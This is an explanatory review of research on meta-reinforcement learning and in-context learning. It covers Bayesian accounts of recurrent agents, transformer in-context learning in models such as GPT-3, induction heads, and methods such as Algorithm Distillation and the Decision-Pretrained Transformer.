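Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on six kinds of task, some of which required the agent to keep track of changes or give up reward to get information. In the Tiger task, for example, one of two doors hides a treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen before choosing, at a penalty of 1, but what it hears is sometimes wrong. If the hints are right 80% of the time, opening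 a door after one hint loses 12 on average, while opening a door after two hints that agree gains about 3.5. In a harder version, the tiger can move, so old hints become unreliable.

An ordinary RL² agent earned nearly the best possible reward on most of the tasks. But translating the ideal beliefs into the agent's recurrent state worked poorly throughout, even when the agent's rewards were nearly perfect. The agent could therefore perform well without the kind of compact memory the theory describes.

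The behaviour also fell short on two tasks, the hardest version of Tiger and the 11-armed bandit. In the bandit task, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information in its payout. The 2016 agent had solved almost the same problem, but Wang and colleagues had given each possible payout its own input. Kuo and colleagues did not, so their agent also had to learn how to interpret the payout.

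They then separated learning about the task from learning to act. They trained the recurrent network only to predict the next observation and reward, and trained a feedforward network on reward to choose actions. This agent solved both tasks on which RL² had fallen short. Its beliefs, stored in a narrow layer after the recurrent one, were also much closer to the ideal learner's. Training the recurrent network on reward as well did not improve the match. The design resembles Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model of the brain.

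The modified agent also did better when the task changed. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a version of Tiger with a moving tiger and hints that were right 70% of the time, then tested them with hints that were right 80% of the time. The modified agent lost an average of 15.9, while RL² lost 25.6. But the training task was the hardest version of Tiger, and RL² had already fallen short on it, so its larger loss may reflect poorer learning in training as well as poorer generalization.

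### How the inner loop differs from gradient descent

If the inner loop is close to Bayesian inference, it should learn things in a different order from a network that adjusts its weights by gradient descent. Rabinowitz tested this on three kinds of task in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019).

The simplest task was to learn a linear rule from examples. Such a rule may have strong and weak parts, as when the output equals 5 times one input plus 0.1 times another. Gradient descent learns the strong part first, because mistakes about it cause larger errors. An LSTM trained on many such rules learned both parts at about the same time, as does an ideal Bayesian learner that knows the family of rules.

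In the second task, the learner had to fit a wavy curve made of five frequencies. The third was a bandit with five contexts, each with a different best action. The table shows, for each task, how many times longer the harder part took to learn than the easier part.

| Task | Parts compared | Gradient descent | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | A part 50 times weaker than another | 9 | 1.05 |
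| Wavy curve | Highest and lowest frequency | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Bandit with contexts | Last and first context learned | about 400 | 4.3 |

The large delay in the bandit comes from interference. As an ordinary learner discovers the best action in one context, it also takes that action more often in the others, which keeps it from exploring them. When Rabinowitz gave each context its own network, the delay for gradient descent fell from about 400 to 2. Separate networks made little difference for the LSTM, whose delay fell from 4.3 to 3.9. The LSTM had learned from its training tasks that the best action in one context doesn't predict the best action in another.

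These results come from training on many tasks, not from the type of network. When Rabinowitz trained an LSTM on a single linear rule in the ordinary way, it too learned the strong part first. The experiments therefore rule out plain gradient descent as a description of the inner loop, but not every variant of it. A learner that rescaled its steps to suit the family of tasks could also learn strong and weak parts together.

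The trained LSTMs also failed, as one would expect, on tasks that were rare or absent in training. When an effect was larger than almost all those in training, they learned only part of it. An LSTM trained only on the three higher frequencies of the wavy curves did not fit the lower ones at all. A Bayesian learner behaves similarly when its prior gives no probability to what it observes.

### What the memory carries from one attempt to the next

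*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposed that the hidden state serves as a belief state about which task the agent faces. To test this, Alver and Precup compared RL² with an agent whose memory they erased after each attempt. From the second attempt onwards, they told this agent which task it faced. If RL² carries over only its belief about the task, the two agents should perform equally well.

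Both agents succeeded in two very simple environments. One was a bandit in which one of two arms always paid and the other never did. Over ten pulls, both agents earned 9.5 on average, the best possible score because the first pull has to be a guess. The other was a corridor with a goal at one end, where both agents searched for the goal on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second.

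These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. Each environment had only two tasks, so the agent had to remember one bit, and any memory that kept this bit would have produced the same scores. The researchers also compared only behaviour, not activations. Mikulik's simulation test is much more informative because it compares memory states directly.

Alver and Precup also use the idea to explain earlier failures. An agent that rarely receives a reward has little evidence about its task, and an agent trained only on forward movement has not learned that a task may require moving backwards. Their explanation for Alchemy, that the game was too complex for the agent to form accurate beliefs, is less convincing. V-MPO succeeded in the simplified game once it was also trained to report the hidden chemistry, which suggests that the network could form suitable beliefs there.

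More recent work has examined what happens after the agent has identified its task. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* found that, in mazes and video games, the agent's hidden state settles into a loop that repeats on each attempt, even without a reset. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the environment, the agent soon returned to the same loop. The loops appeared in three network designs and with two very different training methods. This is compatible with the Bayesian account. Once an agent is certain where the goal is, another successful attempt gives it nothing to update, so it only has to remember where it is in the routine.

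### What the Bayesian account assumes

The derivation describes the best strategy for the training objective. A real network reaches it only if it has enough capacity, training succeeds, and the test tasks come from the training distribution.

Mikulik and colleagues tested the effect of limited memory by replacing the LSTM with feedforward networks that received only a window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. On some tasks, a window that covered the whole lifetime nearly matched the LSTM, but on others performance stopped improving before it reached the LSTM's level.

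A network with enough capacity can still fail to train successfully. Duan and colleagues' agents on the 500-pull bandits and Norman and Clune's agents with the safe arm were both trained on objectives whose optimum is Bayes-optimal behavior, but they did not reach it. Mikulik's 14 tasks were small enough for training to work well, so those results do not show how close larger agents come to Bayes-optimal behavior.

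Even a perfect Bayesian learner can predict badly if its prior excludes the task it faces. Suppose the predictor trained on 80% and 20% coins receives a fair coin, which lands heads 52 times and tails 48 times. A learner whose prior included a fair coin would predict heads with a probability of about 0.5. But this predictor's prior includes only the two biased coins, and the four extra heads favour the 80% coin by 256 to 1, so it predicts heads with a probability of almost 0.8. More tosses will not correct this, because evidence cannot raise the probability of a coin that the prior rules out. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained on arms whose payout rates add up to 1 had a similar problem with independent arms.

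## How far did this work anticipate in-context learning in language models?

In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Yet when a user typed in a few worked examples of a task, the model often continued the task correctly with its weights frozen. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes this as meta-learning. The initial training on text, called pretraining, is the outer loop. In-context learning is the inner loop, which runs while the model processes a single sequence.

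"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, compares the model with several earlier kinds of meta-learning, including MAML. It calls GPT-3 "most structurally similar to RL2" and says it also resembles the 2001 networks of Hochreiter and colleagues. All three adapt through their activations, while a separate outer loop changes the weights.

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both the RL² and GPT-3 papers, so people at OpenAI knew about RL². That does not mean OpenAI derived GPT-3 from it. Brown and colleagues describe their training method as a scaled-up version of the one used for GPT-2, an earlier language model.

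### What the examples in a prompt add

A bandit agent that knows nothing about the arms can only guess, whereas GPT-3 can often answer correctly before it sees any examples. On a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fitted in its input. The examples do not contain the answers to new questions, so the facts must come from the weights. The examples probably help mostly by showing what kind of answer the user wants.

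Other tasks depend more on the input, such as using an invented word after reading its definition or removing random symbols from a word. Larger models also tended to gain more from examples than smaller ones did.

Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns such tasks from scratch or recognizes them from its training. The same doubt applies to Hochreiter's network, which had almost certainly encountered the Boolean functions it "learned" before. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains the difficulty in terms of the two loops, since a problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one.

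Numerical problems are a better test, because a model is unlikely to have memorized the numbers. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 received pairs of numbers and had to predict the next value. It matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression with standard prior assumptions. Its predictions also improved from one regression task to the next within the same prompt, apparently because its own prior assumptions shifted to fit the kind of task it was getting. The standard assumptions used in the Bayesian regression may fit the tasks poorly, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 can beat the best possible Bayesian method, but it is hard to explain as recall of stored answers.

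### How the two kinds of training differ

| | Meta-RL agents of 2016 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-loop signal | total reward over a lifetime | probability given to the correct next token |
| Task distribution | designed by researchers | incidental to the text |
| Start of a new task | memory reset | marker between documents, no reset |
| Inner-loop input | the agent's own actions and rewards | examples or instructions from a user |
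| Memory | hidden state of fixed size | activations for up to 2,048 tokens |
| Exploration | often necessary | not needed |

GPT-3's outer loop is much easier to run than the agents' because GPT-3 is trained with the correct answer at every token. In this respect it is closer to Hochreiter's network than to RL², so the Bayesian derivation for log-loss applies to it more directly than to the agents.

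Nobody divided GPT-3's training text into tasks, but Brown and colleagues suggest that a large body of text contains a broad, "natural" distribution of them. For example, a web page may list English words with their French translations. A model that can use the pattern in the first three lines will predict the remaining lines better, so the outer loop reinforces that ability.

Tasks are also less cleanly separated in language model training. GPT-3 was trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens, which often contained several unrelated documents separated by a marker. Text before the marker stayed in the model's context, and the model had to learn to ignore it. The flag in RL² had the opposite purpose, because it marked a new attempt at the same task.

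The largest difference is exploration. A GPT-3 prompt already contains the answers to its examples, and the model doesn't choose which examples it sees. It never has to give up reward for information, as the agent on the 11-armed bandit did. GPT-3 therefore resembles RL² in how the network stores what it learns, but not in how it gets its evidence.

Researchers still disagree on the terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a static form of meta-learning, because the examples leave the weights unchanged. But it reverses Brown and colleagues' names for the loops, treating the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples as guiding the outer one.

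### Attention came to meta-RL in 2017

Meta-RL researchers had begun to replace the fixed-size hidden state three years before GPT-3. Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, argued that recurrent memory is a bottleneck, because a recurrent network has to carry each piece of information through every step until it needs it. Their network, SNAIL, reads from its past more directly. It combines two kinds of layer:

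- Temporal convolutions mix information from steps at set distances in the past.
- Attention layers compare a "query" from the current step with a "key" for each earlier step, and read most from the steps whose keys match best.

Attention is also the main component of a transformer. SNAIL otherwise followed RL², with the same inputs and the same kind of outer loop. The table gives average total rewards on bandits with 50 arms.

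| Pulls | Random | Recurrent network | SNAIL | Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.8 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 438.9 | 442.6 | 463.7 |
| 1,000 | 499.8 | 847.4 | 889.8 | 944.1 |

SNAIL had no real advantage over the recurrent network at 100 pulls. At 1,000, it achieved about 88% of the Gittins index's gain over random play, compared with 78% for the recurrent network. It also remembered large mazes better. Its average route was 25% shorter on the second attempt than on the first, falling from 140.5 steps to 105.9, while the recurrent agent's was about 16% shorter.

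Mishra and colleagues describe SNAIL as easier to train, which may explain these gains in long lifetimes as much as its larger memory does. The gains would be expected if memory were the bottleneck, but Duan and colleagues' imitation experiment had shown that a recurrent network could match Gittins over 500 pulls.

### Why predicting text might teach a model to learn

Most text is not a list of questions and answers, so it is not obvious why predicting it should teach a model to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the coherence of documents is enough to teach this. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the rest of the page better if it infers early that the text is a biography. If a user later types "Albert Einstein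 was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can infer the same pattern and continue with "Polish".

In their theory, a hidden "concept" determines which tokens tend to follow which in a document. The concept corresponds to the task in meta-RL, and the document to a lifetime. The model's best prediction is again the posterior predictive, with concepts in place of tasks.

But a prompt is unlike the documents in training. In a biography, an occupation follows "German". In the prompt, another person's name does. Each join between examples is therefore misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival concept *r*

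*Σ over j of Dⱼ(c ‖ r) > ε*

Here *c* is the concept behind the prompt, *Dⱼ(c ‖ r)* measures how strongly the *j*-th token of an example favours *c* over another concept *r* on average, and *ε* is a limit on the error from the joins. If each example favours the right concept by 3 bits and each join removes at most 2 bits, each example adds at least 1 bit, and ten examples shift the odds by a factor of at least 1,000. If a join could remove 4 bits, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence but no more joins.

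To test the idea, they built a small artificial language called GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 training documents. The table shows accuracy on prompts with 64 examples for the version with the smallest vocabulary.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 95.8% |

When the researchers trained a transformer on only one concept, adding examples to its prompt did not help. In-context learning failed when the training documents were random sequences, so the model needs several coherent kinds of document, not just a variety of tokens. It also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training.

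The results show that a network can learn from lists of examples without training on such lists. They are less informative about training on web text, because every GINC document follows one of five concepts that the researchers designed. This makes GINC close to a meta-learning task family. Real text may have a similar structure, but the theory only assumes this.

### Which data produce in-context learning

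Adam Santoro and Jane Wang, who did pioneering work on memory-based meta-learning, helped investigate which features of the training data lead to in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used the handwritten characters from Santoro's 2016 experiments, but kept each character's label fixed throughout training instead of reshuffling the labels. The transformer saw eight labelled images and then had to label a ninth. It could do this by storing all the labels in its weights or, if the same character had appeared among the eight images, by copying the label from there.

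The researchers then tested each ability separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network two new characters, four times each, with randomly assigned labels, so that guessing was right half the time. To test "in-weights" learning, they asked for the label of a familiar character that was not among the eight images.

Several features of the training data made in-context learning stronger:

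- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the character that the network has to label also appears three times among the eight images. Words behave similarly, since a rare name that occurs once on a page is likely to occur there again.
- **Many rare characters.** In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. The network saw each one less often, which made memorizing labels less useful.
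- **Changing meanings.** It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, much as "bank" can mean different things in different documents.

Whatever strengthened in-context learning tended to weaken in-weights learning. Language models have both abilities, so Chan and colleagues looked for data that would produce both. They made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the *x*-th most common one proportional to 1/*xᵅ*. At *α* = 0, all characters were equally common, and the network learned only in context. With a large *α*, it memorized the common characters and lost the ability to learn in context. At *α* = 1, it learned both in context and in weights. With 12,800 characters and *α* = 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of all appearances, and thousands of others hardly ever appear. Word frequencies in natural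 languages also follow this rule with *α* close to 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the details of training.

A closely related explanation applies to the agents of 2016, which learned in their hidden states because their weights could not store the answer to a new bandit. In Chan's experiments, the weights could in principle store every label, but learning the labels of rare characters this way takes so long that copying from the context is easier. Text seems to create by accident the same pressure to learn from context that meta-RL researchers created on purpose.

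Chan and colleagues also trained LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size on the same data. None did better than chance at in-context learning, even after a wide search over training settings. This seems to conflict directly with Xie's results, where LSTMs beat the transformers, and with all the meta-RL work.

The tasks place very different demands on memory, which probably explains much of the conflict. In GINC, the network has to identify one of five concepts, which takes less than 2.4 bits. In Chan's task, it has to retain up to eight images with their labels and find the one that matches a new image. Santoro's LSTM struggled with a similar task in 2016, while a network with an external memory did well. Santoro's networks had to learn in context during training, whereas Chan's had an alternative. The evidence therefore suggests that recurrent networks can learn in context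 when the task family requires it and a compact summary is enough, but that they are much less likely to pick up the ability incidentally.

### How many tasks are enough?

In-context learning failed on unseen concepts in GINC, but Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that whether it can go beyond the tasks in training depends on how many of them there are. Each of their tasks has eight hidden weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a noisy weighted sum of them, and predicts each sum from its inputs and the earlier examples. They drew a fixed set of tasks at the start and trained the network only on those.

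They compared the trained transformers with two ideal learners. The "specialist" assumes that every task comes from the training set. The "generalist" allows any coefficients drawn from a bell curve, and its solution is a standard method called ridge regression. With a single coefficient, the generalist's estimate is

*Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)*

where *x* is an input, *y* is its target and *σ²* is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. Suppose the training set contains only the coefficients 0.2 and 1.0, the true coefficient is 0.7, and the learner sees ten examples that all have *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.7. The generalist estimates 7/10.25, or about 0.68. The specialist has to divide its belief between 0.2 and 1.0. The examples favour 1.0 by about 25 to 1, so its estimate is 0.97. This is the same kind of error that the predictor trained on two biased coins made with a fair coin.

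| Tasks in training | What the transformer does | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | matches the specialist and does badly on new tasks | stays a specialist |
| About 1,000 to 16,000 | falls between the two | moves away from the generalist |
| About 33,000 or more | comes close to the generalist, even on new tasks | moves closer to the generalist |

The last row is surprising because the transformer learned the more general method even though it trained on each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times and the specialist would still have had a lower training loss. Further training on the same tasks made the transformer more general still. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, which is a modest rise given that the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially.

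Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, but their generalist is also a Bayesian learner, with a wider prior than the training set justifies. Their result is compatible with Mikulik and colleagues' finding that trained LSTMs behave almost exactly like ideal Bayesian learners. Mikulik and colleagues could draw a new task for every lifetime, so their training tasks were a fair sample of the whole family. The Raventós experiment refutes only the stronger idea that the prior must be exactly the set of tasks in training.

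There is also evidence against the Bayesian account itself for large language models. In the earlier bag-of-coins example, an ideal learner gives heads a probability of 0.68 after a first heads. Another heads would raise this to about 0.76, and a tails would lower it to 0.5. The average of these two predictions, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.68 again. This is the martingale property: a Bayesian learner cannot expect its own prediction to rise or fall on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research from the same year that found violations of this property in language models and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. So a Bayesian learner may be a useful but inexact description of these models.

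Meta-RL researchers already expected task variety to matter. The robot hand's memory held more information about the cube when its training was more varied, and Meta-World's designers had argued in 2019 that narrow task families were holding the field back. But meta-RL researchers had not predicted a threshold of task variety beyond which a network generalizes better than its training objective requires. Nobody knows whether language models have passed such a threshold because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

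### A lookup mechanism inside transformers

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the parts of a transformer that produce in-context learning. Attention heads are the units in a transformer that read from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. It depends on another head in an earlier layer.

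1. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it.
2. The induction head looks for a token whose mark matches the current token. If the current token is A, it finds the B that followed the previous A.
3. It raises the probability that B comes next.

The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same period. When tested on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book after this change, the models were better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting the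 first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could follow from a third, such as a new ability to combine layers. Two interventions make these explanations less likely, at least in small models. One-layer transformers normally develop neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough for an induction head, one-layer models learned in context too. When they removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

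Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence. Removing the induction heads from language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced them to chance at learning artificial sequences from their input. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These models are still small compared with GPT-3, and the task was to predict sequences, which induction heads are good at. Copying alone is not enough for a task like regression, where transformers may do something closer to gradient descent in their activations.

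The external memory in Santoro's 2016 network is a clear precedent for induction heads, since both look up earlier entries by their similarity to the current input. SNAIL's attention layers did the same. Santoro and Mishra trained their networks on tasks that required such a lookup, whereas the transformers developed one from predicting text. The LSTM agents are a weaker precedent, because a bandit agent can reduce its history to a few counts and discard the rest, while a transformer can keep the history and search it.

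### When the ability emerges and fades

Training can also remove in-context learning. In some of Chan's experiments, networks that at first learned in context came to rely more on stored labels as training continued. Raventós and colleagues saw something similar below their threshold, where the network first approached the generalist and then moved away from it as it mastered the training tasks. In their smaller model, having four times as many tasks roughly doubled the training time before the network began to move away.

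Researchers have since studied this fading in its own right. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites a 2023 paper called "The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers", and another that attributes both the rise and the fall of in-context learning to "strategy coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition between ways of solving the task.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. The time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the input length. They also proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the induction head. Because the model and task were so simple, the quadratic relationship may not hold for full language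 models.

Models can lose in-context learning when the same tasks keep recurring in training. The 2016 agents were unlikely to lose this ability because they kept meeting new bandit problems. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the advantage on later tokens stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, possibly because text always contains rare names and phrases that are not worth memorizing. However, Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanism behind this score could change even while the score stays constant.

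### What researchers expected before GPT-3

Meta-RL researchers anticipated that a network could learn through changes in its activations, and that training on varied tasks would make it do so. They did not expect that predicting ordinary text would provide those tasks.

In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), including several of the researchers behind the 2016 agents, responded to the criticism that deep reinforcement learning needs far more data than people do. They argue that it is slow partly because an untrained network makes only weak assumptions about what it will encounter. Someone with a new phone learns to use it quickly because experience with other phones has narrowed down how it might work. Slow training on many related tasks can give a network similar assumptions, which let it learn a new task quickly.

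This principle describes GPT-3 well. But the method in the review trains a recurrent network on related reinforcement learning tasks, and Botvinick and colleagues were interested in theories of the brain and in agents that need less data. Preparing a model for almost any kind of text adds surprisingly little to its prediction loss, even though they also stress that a learner is faster when it considers fewer hypotheses. By the bound from the Bayesian derivation, an ideal learner loses at most 20 bits in total if it has to identify one of a million equally likely tasks.

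Mishra and colleagues came close to anticipating in-context learning in language models in 2017. They had a network with attention that learned new tasks from its input, and they wrote that it would probably also do well at language modelling. They treated language modelling as another application of their design and did not suggest that training on language could itself produce a meta-learner.

Language researchers had better evidence by 2019, when GPT-2 showed the first signs of in-context learning. But it answered only 4% of the questions correctly on one standard test, and in 2020 Brown and colleagues still described the approach as far inferior to training a model on each task.

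Ortega and colleagues came closest to a forecast in May 2019, a year before GPT-3, when they argued that meta-learning can arise from a single stream of data. Language model training can fairly be described, in the abstract, as predicting such a stream. However, they did not mention text, and they presented the possibility as a safety problem rather than a way to build more capable systems. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that meta-learning depends on skilful design of the class of tasks.

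## Can transformers and language models learn by trial and error in context?

An agent that learns by trial and error has to produce its own examples, unlike GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt. Transformers can do this with frozen weights if researchers train them for it. Some researchers keep the reward-driven outer loop of RL² and only replace its recurrent memory with a transformer. Others train transformers to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm as it learns, or to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and their results. Language models without such training explored poorly in 2024, even on bandit problems. By late 2026, the strongest models scored well on unfamiliar games that a player has to work out by playing.

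### Meta-RL with a transformer memory

A transformer can replace the recurrent network in RL², but transformers are hard to train on reward. In *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, Melo (2022) notes that Mishra and colleagues had tried an ordinary transformer on bandits and found that it did no better than random play. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, so an unstable start can ruin its exploration and leave it with little to learn from. Melo dealt with this by multiplying some of the initial weights by 0.67 × *N*^(−1/4), where *N* is the number of layers, which makes them smaller (the factor is about 0.47 for four layers). The outer loop then maximized reward over two attempts joined into one lifetime, as in RL².

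In one test, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed without being told what it was. The frozen transformer reached its best performance within about 20 steps. After training on targets from 0 to 3, it also clearly beat RL², MAML and two other methods on targets from 3 to 4. It did less well on a pushing task in which the same experience could come from several different tasks, where a method that explicitly represents its uncertainty about the task did better.

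DeepMind used a transformer memory on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an agent called AdA that acts in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task has a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when certain objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, and AdA gets a reward only when it achieves the goal, so it has to experiment. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. In training, a lifetime had between one and six attempts.

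The world allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the team drew a training pool of 25 billion from them. Most randomly chosen tasks would have been too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so the software kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA's estimated regret was highest and trained it on those. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random. AdA also spent its first four billion training steps partly imitating a smaller agent the team had already trained. The single-player AdA has 353 million weights, and the two-player version has 533 million.

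Memory design mattered more here than in the earlier bandit and Alchemy experiments. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt, but it closed most of the gap with the transformer when the team added attention over its stored activations. A single hidden state probably can't summarize a lifetime of up to 1,800 steps, each with a new image. Task variety helped too. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the bigger pool.

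AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose with practice at least as steeply as that of human players, especially over the first few attempts. However, the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People also solved some tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

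The comparison shows that AdA's inner loop learns about as fast as humans do on these tasks, but it leaves out the experience AdA needed beforehand. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at the simulation's 30 frames per second.

Attention over a long history also takes a lot of computation, because doubling the history's length roughly quadruples the amount. *METTA* avoids most of this computation by giving the agent a memory that is itself a small network. The memory's weights change by gradient descent as the agent acts and are reset for each attempt, but the agent keeps a short summary of every earlier attempt. The agent succeeded on more than half of the held-out Meta-World tasks, compared with about a third for RL² in 2019, though changes to the benchmark make that comparison rough. The memory's changing weights act as a hidden state, which blurs the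 distinction between weights and activations.

### Imitating an algorithm while it learns

In *Algorithm Distillation*, the outer loop does not use reward at all. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, proceeded as follows:

1. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from its first random moves to its final skill.
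2. They trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from the observations, actions and rewards before it.
3. They froze the transformer, gave it a new task and an empty context, and let it act on its own predictions.

The training loss is the log-loss on the actions:

*L(θ) = −Σ over tasks Σₜ log P(aₜ | history before t, current observation; θ)*

The actions in a saved history improve over time. A transformer that sees several attempts must therefore predict this improvement to predict the next action well. When it later acts on a new task, its own attempts become the history, and it keeps improving on them.

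Two controls support this explanation. First, when the researchers trained the same kind of transformer on play by fully trained experts, which shows no improvement, it failed to explore and learn in most environments. Second, in a game with an invisible key and an invisible door, the original transformer learned well only if its context covered two to four attempts.

That game has 6,561 possible tasks, because the key and the door can each be in any of 81 places. Training included fewer than 2,000 of them, but the frozen transformer came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new. In the simple grid environments, it matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional water maze, it came within 13% of RL².

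Most surprisingly, the transformer needed less experience to learn than the algorithm it copied. Part of the reason is that the original algorithm ran many agents in parallel and pooled what they learned. Each saved history follows just one agent, which therefore appears to improve faster than its own experience would allow, and the transformer learned to improve at that faster pace. Keeping only every tenth attempt from a single-agent algorithm had a similar effect, because the transformer had to predict ten attempts' progress at once. The transformer needed less experience only on new tasks, since its training data in the grid environments came from 2,000 complete learning runs. The original algorithm also reached slightly higher final scores.

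In a bandit experiment, how well an agent generalized depended on how it was trained. The better arms were odd-numbered in 95% of training tasks and even-numbered in 95% of test tasks. A transformer trained to imitate UCB did nearly as well as UCB on the test tasks, while RL², which is trained on reward, failed on them. The Bayesian account predicts this failure, because an agent trained on reward does better in training if it learns that odd arms are usually better. UCB doesn't favor odd arms, so its imitator has no such bias to copy.

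Imitating a learner can also produce erratic learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that the returns of an agent trained by Algorithm Distillation sometimes dropped sharply from one attempt to the next. They had the transformer predict how well it was likely to do and write the prediction into its context. On one set of grid mazes, their measure of instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%, a small change given that its standard deviation between mazes was more than 13 percentage points.

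### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler target. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action in a task from a record of play. The record can come from random play because the researchers know each training task and supply the best action themselves. For a bandit, the best action is the arm with the highest average reward.

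The network isn't explicitly trained to explore, yet on new five-armed bandits it had about as little regret over 500 pulls as UCB and Thompson sampling. It explores because of the log-loss. Suppose that in a two-armed bandit, the left arm has a 0.7 probability of being the best, given the record so far. The network minimizes its expected loss by giving "left" a probability of 0.7. If it then samples its action from its predictions, it pulls the left arm 70% of the time and the right arm otherwise. As evidence builds up, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, so the network explores less.

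This is Thompson sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that the network is equivalent to it if the network fits its training distribution perfectly. Ortega and colleagues had already derived the same result for networks that imitate fully informed experts, so this network too would never pull the informative arm of the 11-armed bandit.

The network can still outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, each arm's average reward depended on a few features that all the tasks shared. The training data came from Thompson sampling that ignored these features, but the trained network did almost as well as an algorithm that was given them in advance. Using the features lowers the theoretical limit on regret over *K* pulls from roughly √(*AK*) to *d*√*K*, where *A* is the number of arms and *d* the number of features. With 400 arms and 5 features, this is a fourfold reduction,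 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

In a task set in a dark room with a hidden goal, the researchers gave the network records of random play that averaged a reward of 1.1. The network then earned 61.5 on goals that were not in its training data. When it had to collect its own data, it finished with a higher score than RL². However, RL² had trained to adapt within only four attempts, while the other methods had up to 40.

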